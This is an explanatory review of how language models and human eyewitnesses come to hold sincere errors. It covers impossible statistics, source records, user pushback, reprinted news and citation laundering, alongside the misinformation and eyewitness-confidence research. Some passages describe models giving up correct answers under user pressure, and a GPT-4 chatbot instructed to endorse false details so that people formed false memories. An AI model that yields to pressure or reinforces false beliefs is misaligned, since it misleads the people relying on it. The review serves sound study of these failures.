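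The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen 32B, OLMo 3.1 Think and GPT-5.4. When the analyst stood alone against the other three, a sound description of method moved the models most of the way toward the analyst's figure. Valid statistics moved them further, and impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further movement. Unsuitable jargon had little effect, so technical language alone was not enough to sway the models. In a version that didn't ask for an estimate, they picked the analyst as the most credible source 76–100% of the time when the analyst gave impossible statistics, compared with 7–36% when the analyst made a bare claim.

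To test whether the models could recognize that the numbers were impossible, Pradhan and Goley showed them only the analyst's message and asked for a statistical review. The models criticized every message, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. All six models named the narrow interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five caught the correlation in 75–97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. The models rarely caught the p-value, with rates from 0% to 23%.

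These differences affect what the 74% means. In the advertising threads, the models mostly couldn't spot the flaw, so they couldn't allow for it. In the retention threads, they could spot it and made some allowance. Averaged over all the retention threads, Sonnet 4.5 gave the analyst 66% of the total influence with valid statistics and 44% with impossible ones, the same as with no statistics. The disease threads are the strongest evidence for Pradhan and Goley's claim that models can detect bad statistics but don't use that ability when combining sources. Most models caught the impossible correlation in isolation, yet all six gave the analyst slightly more influence with it than with a valid one.

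Even when a model noticed the problem, it often endorsed the analyst. In the retention threads, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in 15% of its chains of thought and endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. Sonnet 4.5 questioned it in 29% and endorsed the analyst in 48% of those. In the thread where it estimated 52–55%, Sonnet called the interval suspicious and wrote "Something seems off", but still decided to give the analyst significant weight. In the disease threads, the Claude models questioned the correlation in at most 6% of cases and endorsed the analyst in 87–96% of those.

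Pradhan and Goley also examined the two open models, Qwen and OLMo, using probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. When a model was given only the analyst's message, a probe could distinguish valid numbers from impossible ones well above chance, even in a subject it hadn't been trained on, but when the model was given the whole thread, the same kind of probe did little better than guessing. In a busy thread, these models may therefore fail to detect the flaw, rather than detect it and ignore it, although a simple probe could also miss a signal stored in a more complicated form.

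Finally, Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions. The first told the models to evaluate all sources critically, which made little difference. The second told them to check that each source's statistics were consistent. The third listed the exact checks that would expose the flaws, which no real user could write without already knowing the flaws. The second and third lowered some models' trust in impossible statistics but usually lowered their trust in valid ones too, a result Pradhan and Goley call blanket skepticism.

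That fits Sonnet 4.5 under the second instruction, where its index fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones. It fits Opus 4.5 less well, because its index fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones. Opus 4.5 had treated the two almost identically, and now it treated them quite differently. It also lost some trust in good evidence, but that may be an acceptable tradeoff.

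### Recognizing the better source without relying on it

Models show a similar gap between knowing which source is more reliable and using that knowledge. For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 short scenarios and tested 13 models on them. In the most direct test, two sources disagreed about a fact. One had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model which source had the better record and which of the two answers the model supported. They then swapped only the records and counted how often the model's answer changed to match.

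If we take the records at face value and treat the two answers as equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 1 in favor of the better source, so the best guess should change with every swap. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source, and the swap moved its choices by 100 percentage points, as it should. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-5.4 always identified the better source, but its choices moved by 6 points. Claude Opus 4.7's choices moved by 33 points.

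The failure was partly due to how the facts were presented. Swapping the records initially moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 1 point, but by 26 points after the researchers restated the relevant facts in plain prose. Arranging the same facts as a ledger made no further difference, but adding a general rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64 points. Results were similar for Qwen3.6-27B, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not use the records in any version. The scenarios are artificial, and their sources come with a score out of eight, which real sources rarely have.

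Older models were bad at judging how much to trust real news sites. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, for a number, such as the share of Americans who held some opinion in a given year. They then told the model that a named news site gave a different figure, sometimes two or three times too high or too low, and asked again. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the models were barely more likely to change their answers for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving toward true figures and away from false ones, but no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

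Simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate the site's reliability before it answered, did help in this case. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Pradhan and Goley, because a model can often recall a newspaper's reputation but has to do a calculation to test a confidence interval.

Research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, show the same gap. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding one misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%. They used only documents that five models with search tools had all classified as misleading, and three of those models also powered the agents that were misled. Telling the agents to verify what they read, or having another agent check the finished report, lowered the rate, but not to zero. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which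 tests media literacy, similarly concluded that earlier models could recognize poor sources but had trouble not copying from them.

### Caution is not discrimination

A model that doubted everything it read would be useless, and so would one that hedged every summary because someone might have forged the document. In the wind gauge example, a reporter that distrusts the gauge completely can say "20% chance of still air" every morning. It will be perfectly calibrated, because the air is still on 20% of days, and its Brier score will be 0.16. A reporter that knows the gauge jams 10% of the time, and adjusts each reading accordingly, is also calibrated, but it gets a better score of 0.08 because its probabilities change with the weather.

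The aim is to believe good evidence more readily than bad. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) calls the human version "calibrated vigilance", which means scrutinizing claims in proportion to how unreliable they are likely to be.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured discrimination and caution separately in seven models. They collected questions that a model consistently got right and others that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then disputed the model's answer, pushing it toward a wrong answer in the first group and the right one in the second, in the same words. Let H be the share of cases in which the model gave way to a user who was right, and F the share in which it gave way to a user who was wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, turns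 these into two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ measures how well a model distinguishes good corrections from bad ones, and c measures its tendency to reject corrections of either kind. Suppose one model accepts 84% of good corrections and 16% of bad ones, while another accepts 50% and 2%. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they distinguish good from bad about equally well. The second accepts far fewer bad corrections only because it rejects more corrections of both kinds (its c is about 1, against 0 for the first).

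Only the two GPT-6 models, Luna and Luna Pro, were good at telling right users from wrong ones, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. They gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. Llama 3.3 70B did so in at least 96%, and its d′ can't be estimated reliably because it gave way to right users just as often. Three Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell in between, with d′ below 0.9.

Some of the users cited a textbook, which was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. The models had no way to look it up. Compared with plain disagreement, citations made five of the seven models, including both GPT-6 models, more likely to give way, and made four worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong. Forceful wording had little effect by comparison, and the GPT-6 models gave way less often as the wording got stronger.

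Basta and colleagues also tried an instruction to change an answer only if re-examining the question, or some fact the model could check, supported the change. When users claimed authority, Llama's rate of giving way to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%. But its rate of accepting correct objections also fell, from 99% to 38%, so the first figure alone overstates the instruction's success. GPT-6 Luna also became more cautious, but it didn't get better at telling correct objections from wrong ones.

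The models did much better when they had something reliable to check. In a second experiment, they acted as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven never made the change without that confirmation, however hard the customer pushed. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned almost every correct answer in the first experiment. Similarly, most of the stronger models in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios were nearly always right once a trusted record settled the disputed fact. The weather reporter's equivalent would be a second gauge that it has good reason to trust. These checks only work if nobody can forge the system message or the second gauge's readings.

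## Sincere error in human witnesses

Psychologists have studied sincere error in people for much longer than anyone has studied it in AI systems, mostly by testing witnesses to staged crimes and filmed accidents. Experimenters know what happened and control what the witnesses hear afterwards, so they can find out where a mistake came from. In real cases, mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to more than 70% of the 349 convictions that DNA tests overturned in the United States between 1989 and 2016. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, write that no one doubts that most of these witnesses acted in good faith.

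### One word in a question

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began much of this research in the 1970s. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident and estimated how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Five groups of nine students each got a different verb in that question. The estimates averaged 40.8 mph with "smashed", 39.3 with "collided", 38.1 with "bumped", 34.0 with "hit" and 31.8 with "contacted". The cars' real speed affected the estimates less. Four of the films showed staged crashes at 20, 30, 40 and 40 mph, and the average estimates were 37.7, 36.2, 39.7 and 36.1.

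The wording of a question might change a witness's memory, or it might influence only the answer. A witness who can't decide between 30 and 40 mph, for example, might take a hint from the verb in the question without remembering the crash any differently. To test whether memory itself changes, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked a third of the students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, a third the same question with "hit", and the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group with no speed question. Higher speed estimates explained only part of the difference. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people perceive and what they learn later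 can merge into one memory, and that people then can't tell where a given detail came from.

The effect on speed estimates has not held up well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested 1,204 people and found no overall difference between verbs, even between "smashed" and "contacted". People who first wrote a longer description of the accident were less likely to give speed estimates that matched the verb, perhaps because they remembered the accident in more detail. This doesn't refute the finding about broken glass, since Holmes and colleagues didn't question anyone a week later.

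In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Zwaan describes preparations to repeat the study in about 20 languages. Loftus told him that the students may have heard glass breaking in the film, although they saw no broken glass. Some who reported seeing it may therefore have combined a real sound with a suggestive word. But the "hit" group would have heard the same sound, so the sound can't explain the difference between the groups.

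### False details after the event

The evidence is stronger for false details than for suggestive verbs. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction and the others saw a yield sign. The students then answered a questionnaire, which included a question about whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the sign. For about half the students, this question named the wrong sign. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, the students had to choose between a slide with a stop sign and one with a yield sign. They chose correctly 75% of the time if the question had named the right sign and 41% of the time if it had named the wrong one, compared with the 50% expected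 from guessing.

Perhaps the misled students remembered the right sign and chose the wrong one to please the experimenters. In a second experiment, with 90 students, the researchers explained the purpose of the study afterwards and asked which sign each student had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 who had read about the wrong sign and then chosen it, only two answered both parts correctly. But even among students who had chosen the right slide, only 43% got both parts right, so some of the 17 may have forgotten what the questionnaire said.

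In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) tested the same possibility with false details that came from other witnesses. Their participants watched a car accident made in the video game Grand Theft Auto and, in a second session, read statements attributed to people who had also seen it. Those who read about the wrong traffic sign were less likely to report the right one than those who read statements that mentioned no sign. When the researchers then offered four possible answers instead of two and had participants bet points according to their confidence, the effect became smaller but didn't disappear.

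Some misled witnesses, then, seem to say what they think the experimenter expects, while others seem to come to believe the false detail. Only the second group is sincerely mistaken. The first group has a problem with honesty, much like a model that misstates a fact under pressure but answers correctly when asked neutrally.

Witnesses to real crimes often talk to each other before anyone interviews them. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which such conversations made witnesses' memories conform. If three witnesses agree after an hour together in a waiting room, a detective may have only one independent account, which two of them heard from the third.

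Psychologists call these results the misinformation effect. The word "misinformation" now often refers to false news on social media, and Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026), in *False memories to fake news*, trace part of the research on that subject to the work on memory. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies with 59,079 participants. On average, misinformation lowered accuracy by about three quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect, but the results varied so much that there may be several related effects.

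False details distort memory more if they come after a long delay, when the original memory has weakened, or if the witness encounters them several times. According to the 2025 review by Loftus and colleagues, an earlier meta-analysis found that warning people after they had received misinformation cut its effect by nearly half, although in some of the studies the warning did nothing. A warning about the specific false detail works much better than a general one.

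### Where a memory seems to come from

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the best-known explanation of these errors in 1993. According to their theory of source monitoring, memories don't record their origin, so people infer it from qualities such as how much they can see and hear in the memory, whether it includes a time and place, and how it made them feel. They usually do this quickly and without noticing. Sometimes they reason it out, as when someone realizes that she was abroad on the day of a family party and must have heard the story from her brother.

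A student who reads about a yield sign may picture one beside the red car. When the picture comes back twenty minutes later, it has the right car at the right junction and seems like something the student saw, so the student attributes the sign to the event and reports it sincerely. The theory also helps explain why delay matters, because a faded memory of the real sign no longer conflicts with the suggested one. *Qualities of the unreal* (Schooler et al., 1986) mentions earlier findings that people accept a false detail more readily when it is in a parenthetical clause or concerns something inconspicuous. The question about the Datsun similarly asked about a passing car and mentioned the sign only incidentally.

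Reality monitoring is the special case of telling what one perceived from what one imagined. Memories of real events tend to include more detail about sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined events tend to keep more traces of the effort of imagining them. But a vividly imagined scene can pass for a real one. Wixted and Wells cite a study in which imagining a childhood event made people more confident that it had happened.

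In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers worked with participants' relatives to invent a story about the participant getting lost in a shopping mall as a child. After a few interviews, about a quarter of the participants remembered all or part of it. Critics who examined reports from a later replication argued that many of the reports could consist of real memories rather than false ones. Defenders replied that people build false memories partly out of true ones. Source-monitoring theory predicts this, because a person can correctly remember a mall and a fright but be wrong about when, or whether, they occurred together.

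People can also believe that something happened without remembering it. In one study that the 2025 review describes, 70% of participants seemed to develop a false memory of committing a crime in adolescence. A re-analysis with stricter criteria classified 26% as having false memories and another 43% as having false beliefs. Someone with only a false belief could sincerely say "I did it", but if they said "I remember doing it", they would be claiming a memory they didn't have.

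### "Good, you identified the suspect"

Witnesses can also be wrong about how sure they were. Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed this in 1998 with line-ups that did not include the culprit, so every witness who picked someone was mistaken. The experimenters told some of these witnesses, "Good, you identified the suspect." They then asked the witnesses how confident they had been when they made their choice. Those who had been praised remembered being more confident, having a better view of the culprit and paying closer attention to the event than the others did. Most said the comment hadn't influenced them, but they were just as influenced as those who thought it had.

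Nancy Steblay, Wells and Amy Douglass combined such experiments, with about 7,000 participants in total, in *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014). Feedback that confirmed their choice raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. The NSF, an American science funding agency, described experiments led by Wells in which feedback distorted witnesses' reports even when it came 48 hours after the identification. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* extends the finding to 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom. Feedback has a weaker effect on witnesses who chose correctly, so it makes mistaken witnesses sound more like accurate ones.

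Ronald Cotton spent more than ten years in prison after a sincere but mistaken identification, until DNA evidence cleared him. Jennifer Thompson, who had been raped by a stranger, looked at police photographs for nearly five minutes before she said of Cotton, "I think this is the guy." The police then told her things that reinforced her choice, and by the trial in 1985 she was certain. In 2000, Thompson wrote, sincerely but mistakenly, that she had been completely confident when she first saw the photographs.

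### The dispute over first confidence

After cases like this, many American courts decided that a witness's confidence means little. New Jersey instructs juries that confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy. In a 2014 brief, the American Psychological Association cited research in which as many as 40% of the witnesses who identified someone were wrong but said they were 90–100% confident.

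Wixted and Wells think the courts are wrong to treat a witness's first statement of confidence and her later ones alike. They read laboratory and field studies as showing that a witness's confidence is strongly related to her accuracy if the police run a fair line-up, nobody steers her, and she states her confidence immediately. They call high-confidence identifications under these conditions "remarkably accurate". Low confidence at the first test is a warning however the police ran it. In most of the DNA cases, the witness who identified an innocent person had been unsure at first. A jury that followed New Jersey's advice to ignore confidence would have missed the best sign that something was wrong.

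*Reasons to doubt the reliability of eyewitness memory* agrees that people have underrated eyewitnesses, but points out that the case for trusting them depends on how often real interviews come close to the ideal conditions. If most witnesses have already talked to a friend or seen a suspect's photograph online, a rule about uncontaminated memories applies to few of them. Garrett, Berkowitz and Loftus (2022) continue the dispute in *Eyewitness Confidence May Not Be Ready for the Courts*. These critics agree that low initial confidence is a warning sign and that confidence in the courtroom is weak evidence, but they don't think high initial confidence is enough by itself.

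Defenders of the link between confidence and accuracy reply that it doesn't require perfect conditions. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) note that Wixted and Wells never said every departure from good procedure ruins the link, only that certain ones do, such as an unfair line-up. Defenders also point to 161 DNA cases in which the police often used very poor procedures. In all 91 cases where the witness's initial confidence could be established, the witness had initially been unsure or had not picked the suspect.

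That is good evidence for taking hesitation seriously but weaker evidence for trusting confident witnesses, because a collection of wrongful convictions contains only mistakes and can't show how often a confident witness is right. The 70 cases without a usable record could also differ from the others, since an officer may be more likely to note hesitation than certainty. The critics' point about ordinary conditions seems the more serious one for a court, which seldom knows everything a witness heard before the first interview.

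### Rules for questioning a witness

Both sides want the police to write down what the witness says at the first test. Wixted and Wells recommend five rules from a 1998 white paper by Wells and colleagues.

A line-up should have one suspect and at least five fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who guesses at random among six people picks an innocent suspect one time in six. If all six are suspects, as in the photographs that Thompson saw, every guess produces an accusation. The suspect also shouldn't stand out. If the witness described a tall man with a moustache, the fillers should be tall men with moustaches. Michael McAlister became a suspect because he looked like a sketch based on a victim's description, and he spent 29 years in prison for another man's crime. When the police find a suspect through a sketch, the fillers should resemble the sketch too.

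The officer should tell the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. "None of them" was the correct answer in every mistaken identification that DNA testing has overturned. But an earlier remark such as "we got the guy" can largely cancel the effect of the officer's warning.

The officer who runs the line-up shouldn't know who the suspect is. Wixted and Wells describe an experiment in which some administrators falsely believed that the culprit stood in a certain position. Witnesses who chose the person in that position were much more confident if their administrator held this belief, even though the administrators had a neutral script and instructions to keep to it. The officer should also record the witness's confidence at once, before anyone comments on the choice.

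All this treats memory as physical evidence, like a blood sample, that investigators can contaminate by handling it. They should therefore test a witness early and rely on the first test rather than later ones. Thompson picked Cotton from a live line-up after she had picked his photograph. By then his face could have been familiar from the crime or from the photograph, and a witness cannot reliably tell which.

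### When the interviewer is a chatbot

In the experiments so far, people supplied the misleading questions and the praise, but Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used a language model for both in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. They showed a silent security video of an armed robbery to 200 people in four groups of 50. One group went straight to the memory test. A second filled in a survey of 25 questions, five of them misleading, such as one about a camera near the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", when the robbers had in fact arrived on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The fourth got them from a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and also commented on each answer.

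The researchers had instructed this last chatbot to endorse the false details. If someone agreed that there was a camera, it replied that this was correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The table shows the share of the five false details that people in each group later reported as real.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
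| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

A scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than a paper-style survey, so the chat format alone probably didn't increase them. Adding feedback to the same questions raised the rate of false memories by almost ten percentage points. An officer's praise has a similar effect, and a human interviewer with the same instructions might have caused as many false memories. Confidence in the false memories was about twice as high with the GPT-4 chatbot as in the group that was asked no questions, while confidence in true memories was about the same in every group.

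The gap between those two groups narrowed from about 26 points to 16 over the week. People who had never used the chatbot began to report false details too, perhaps because the memory test included questions about things like a robber's tattoo. Chan and colleagues suggest that these people confused the sources of what they remembered.

This early result came from a 2023 model that was told to mislead, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would do so. In a 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers, which Loftus and colleagues describe in their review, people saw a set of images and later saw versions that AI had edited or turned into video. Many then remembered details from the altered versions, such as a smile on a woman who wasn't smiling in the original image.

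### What carries over to AI systems

Leading questions probably affect models, though the only direct test of Loftus and Palmer's verbs is small. The blog post *Loftus & Palmer 2.0* (2025) gave an AI model a picture of a car crash and asked for the speed 100 times with each of the five verbs. The two most forceful verbs produced slightly higher estimates, but the rest of the pattern didn't match the original study. The picture was in the model's context the whole time, so the verb could only have changed how the model interpreted the picture, not a memory of the crash. This is closer to the student who takes a hint when unsure. Pressure from users has a larger effect, as Basta and colleagues found when models gave up correct answers because a user disagreed.

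Models differ most from human witnesses in having a context. Unless software has shortened it, the context still holds the original material word for word after a misleading question, so an overseer can check the model's answer against it. Nobody can check Thompson's memory of her attacker that way. The overseer can also restore the context to its state before the misleading question and ask a neutral one instead. This is better than adding a neutral question at the end, where the misleading one could still affect the answer. So the rule about testing only once doesn't apply to a model in the same way. An overseer can question a hundred copies separately, keeping each copy's answer out of the others' contexts, and see how much the answers vary.

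Agreement among copies of an AI system is weaker evidence than agreement among people. If two independent witnesses each have a 20% chance of being wrong, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. Two copies of the weather reporter that read the same jammed gauge will usually be wrong together. They also share whatever false beliefs they acquired in training. Questioning the copies separately can keep them from influencing each other, but they will still have these sources of error in common.

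A blind administrator is easier to arrange for a model than for a human witness. An overseer who suspects one document may word her questions so that they point to it, but she can avoid this by having a colleague who doesn't know about the suspicion write them. A neutral script wasn't enough for human witnesses, because the administrators still influenced them in other ways, such as through tone of voice or glances. A model that receives only text gets neither, so a fixed script removes much more of the risk.

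None of these procedures would catch the jammed gauge. To find that error, the overseer has to check the gauge itself. In the misinformation experiments, the witness sees what really happened before encountering the false detail, so an early interview can record the memory before it is contaminated. The weather reporter never had a correct view of the wind. It is more like a passer-by who sees actors filming a robbery and takes it for a real one. She may remember the scene perfectly, and even a fair interview would only bring out her mistake more clearly. Going back to before the gauge's reading arrived would leave the reporter with only the usual weather to go on.

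An overseer also cannot assume that a model's first statement of confidence is informative. Wixted and Wells's conclusion rests on studies of people recognizing faces, and in Shah and Ozgur's tests, GPT-5 stayed confident when a planted article had misled it. It still makes sense to record a model's confidence before giving it any feedback, but someone would have to test separately how well that confidence predicts accuracy.

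Models resemble human witnesses most closely in what they learned from training, because they can retain a claim without its source, much as a student remembers a yield sign but not the questionnaire that mentioned it. If the claim is false, the model can't trace it to an earlier point in the conversation, because it learned the claim before the conversation began.

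## Source-tracking: knowing where a claim came from

A claim that a model learned in training usually comes without its source. A claim in the context is easier to trace, because the documents are still there and often show who copied whom. Suppose the weather reporter searches the web and finds five sites that give the wind speed as zero, all of which took the figure from the station with the jammed gauge. If the reporter answers "five sites confirm that there is no wind", it believes its answer and has quoted each site correctly, but it has mistaken one reading for five independent ones.

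Source-tracking means remembering where a claim came from and using that to decide how strongly to state it. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) divides this into three steps. The system must first find the claim's origin, which here means discovering that the five sites all trace back to one gauge. It must then decide how strongly it can speak, perhaps settling on "one station's gauge reads zero". Finally, it must keep this judgment attached to the claim when it passes the claim to a user or another model. Each step can fail even when the one before it succeeds.

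### Observation, testimony and hearsay

Someone who sees an event knows of it by direct observation. Jiao and colleagues call a report "testimony" if it comes from a source that itself established the fact, and "hearsay" if it passed through at least one intermediary that did not. Philosophers usually count both as testimony.

In the weather example, the gauge reading is the observation and the station's report is testimony. When a tourism site repeats the report, that is hearsay, and so is the reporter's summary of the tourism site for another model. Much of what a language model reads is hearsay. Hearsay can be accurate, but each relay can introduce an error or drop a qualification, and no relay adds a new observation.

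The phrase "she told me" fits both testimony and hearsay, so knowing who spoke last isn't enough to tell them apart. Jiao and colleagues learned this from a mistake in an early version of their instructions, which defined "told" as hearing the fact from a specific named person. Every relay with a named speaker therefore counted as testimony, and models that seemed to be failing were only following the instructions.

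With the definition corrected, they tested whether models could tell how each person in a chain came to know a fact. A witness tells a second person, who tells a third, and so on for up to six steps. Four of twelve models made no errors. GPT-4o-mini mislabeled 44 of 60 hearsay reports as testimony when it had to work out the chain from shuffled sentences, and 41 when it was given a plain list of who told whom. GPT-4o made no errors with the sentences but mislabeled 29 of 60 with the list, so spelling out the chain doesn't always help.

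### When five pages count as one

Suppose each of five pages favors a claim 4 to 1, meaning that such a page is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the pages are independent, the odds multiply:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1

If the other four pages are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether the first was right or wrong, so they leave the odds at 4 to 1. A reader who started with even odds should be 99.9% sure after five independent pages, but only 80% sure after one page and four copies.

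Many real cases fall between these extremes. Five journalists might each read the same gauge, so that their misreadings are independent but a jammed gauge would mislead them all. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how sure such reports should make a reader. In their setup, each report is right 65% of the time, and a source issues three reports. Suppose all three agree and the reader started with even odds. If the reports err independently, the reader should be 86% sure. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, this falls to 74%, and at 0.6 it falls to 69%. If they always err together, the reader should be only 65% sure, the same as after one report.

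Developers sometimes tell a model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues gave that instruction to four recent models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 cases where reports shared a source label but erred independently. The instruction made them discard good evidence, which raised the average squared distance between their probabilities and the correct answer by 0.044. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies. The models had exact information about how dependent the reports were, which a reader of real web pages seldom has.

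Copies are common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, since many copies fell outside the sample. Most of the copying came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, and syndication.

They then showed models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Phi4, another small model, went from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference for either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report, 76% after three reprints, and none when the note was added. Three reprints provide no more evidence than one report, so the note should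 have lowered its acceptance only to about 64%. It may have treated the note as a sign that the claim was false.

Removing the copies before the model sees them works better for the small models. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed models only one report from each group of copies. The models accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies, and their acceptance of true claims fell by at most 4.2 points.

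### Presenting a hunch as an established fact

LaunderBench tests whether a model's answer reflects where its information came from. One scenario concerns Karneth bronze, an invented alloy. Four authoritative-looking pages put its melting point at 924 °C and describe the figure in terms such as "well established". All four cite a blog by a hobbyist who melts scrap in a garage, never got a clean thermometer reading, and calls the number a hunch. The model receives all five pages, with their citations, and must give the melting point and say how well established it is. GPT-4o-mini replied that the figure was well established because multiple sources documented it. Jiao and colleagues call this citation laundering.

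The 100 scenarios cover 20 subjects, all about invented things so that models couldn't answer from memory. In some, each page cites the one before it, back to the origin of the claim. In others, every page cites the origin directly, or two chains look independent but lead back to the same origin. The origins include forum guesses, unsourced wiki edits and satire that someone took seriously.

A model that doubted every claim would score perfectly on these scenarios, so 96 of them have a matched control in which the same claim is supported by at least two independent primary records. For the alloy, these records include a laboratory report and an entry in a certified registry. Another model classified each answer by whether it presented the claim as established. Its verdicts matched the majority view of five human annotators on all 72 answers sampled.

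The first two columns of figures in the table give the results of this test. The last two come from a second test, explained below.

| Model | Weak claims presented as established | Controls presented as established | Second test: one origin | Second test: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
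| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Seven models presented between 29% and 96% of the weak claims as established, and the other five presented at most 5%. Those five still accepted most of the controls, so they weren't simply cautious. Sonnet accepted the fewest controls, partly because it noticed that the pages had placeholder web addresses. With a plainer prompt it accepted 94 of the 96.

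The six models with the highest laundering rates cited agreement among the sources to justify 79% of their laundered answers. But when one page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as established. The models could act on a warning, but without one, most of the seven often failed to work out from the pages that the figure was unverified.

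The percentages depend on which model wrote the scenarios. The five commercial models among the weaker seven averaged 67% on the main set, written by Claude Opus, but 31% on a smaller set by o3 and 39% on one by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the ten commercial models stayed on its original side of the divide, so the divide is more trustworthy than any single rate. The seven weaker models date from 2024 and 2025. Low cost doesn't explain their results, since GPT-5-mini, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, laundered none of the 100.

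They also tried 20 documented cases of claims that spread online by copying, such as the hoax that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. Given only pages that repeated the claim, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established and Opus presented one. For ten of these cases, the researchers then added the unsourced Wikipedia edit where the claim first appeared. GPT-4o-mini still presented seven of the ten as established, treating the edit as one more source that agreed. Opus had an advantage because it sometimes recalled that a story had been debunked.

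### Reading the links or reading the confession

A model could avoid presenting the hobbyist's guess at the melting point as established fact by following the citations, or just by noticing that the hobbyist admits to guessing. The second method would fail on deliberately corrupted input, because a forger wouldn't include such an admission.

To separate the two, Jiao and colleagues built 100 pairs of page sets, with every page written in the same neutral style. The sets in each pair differed only in two citations. In one set, all the pages led back to a single origin, and in the other, they led back to two origins that didn't cite each other.

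Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed their answers decisively when a claim had two origins instead of one. GPT-5.5 presented the claim as established in 4 of the sets with one origin and 93 of those with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not among the twelve, went from 18 to 99. Haiku and Sonnet had laundered almost nothing in the first test, but here Haiku presented 68 of the single-origin claims as established and Sonnet presented 53. When the researchers rewrote the origins as personal guesses, no model presented more than 4 claims as established in either condition. So in the first test, Haiku and Sonnet had probably been responding to the hobbyist's admission.

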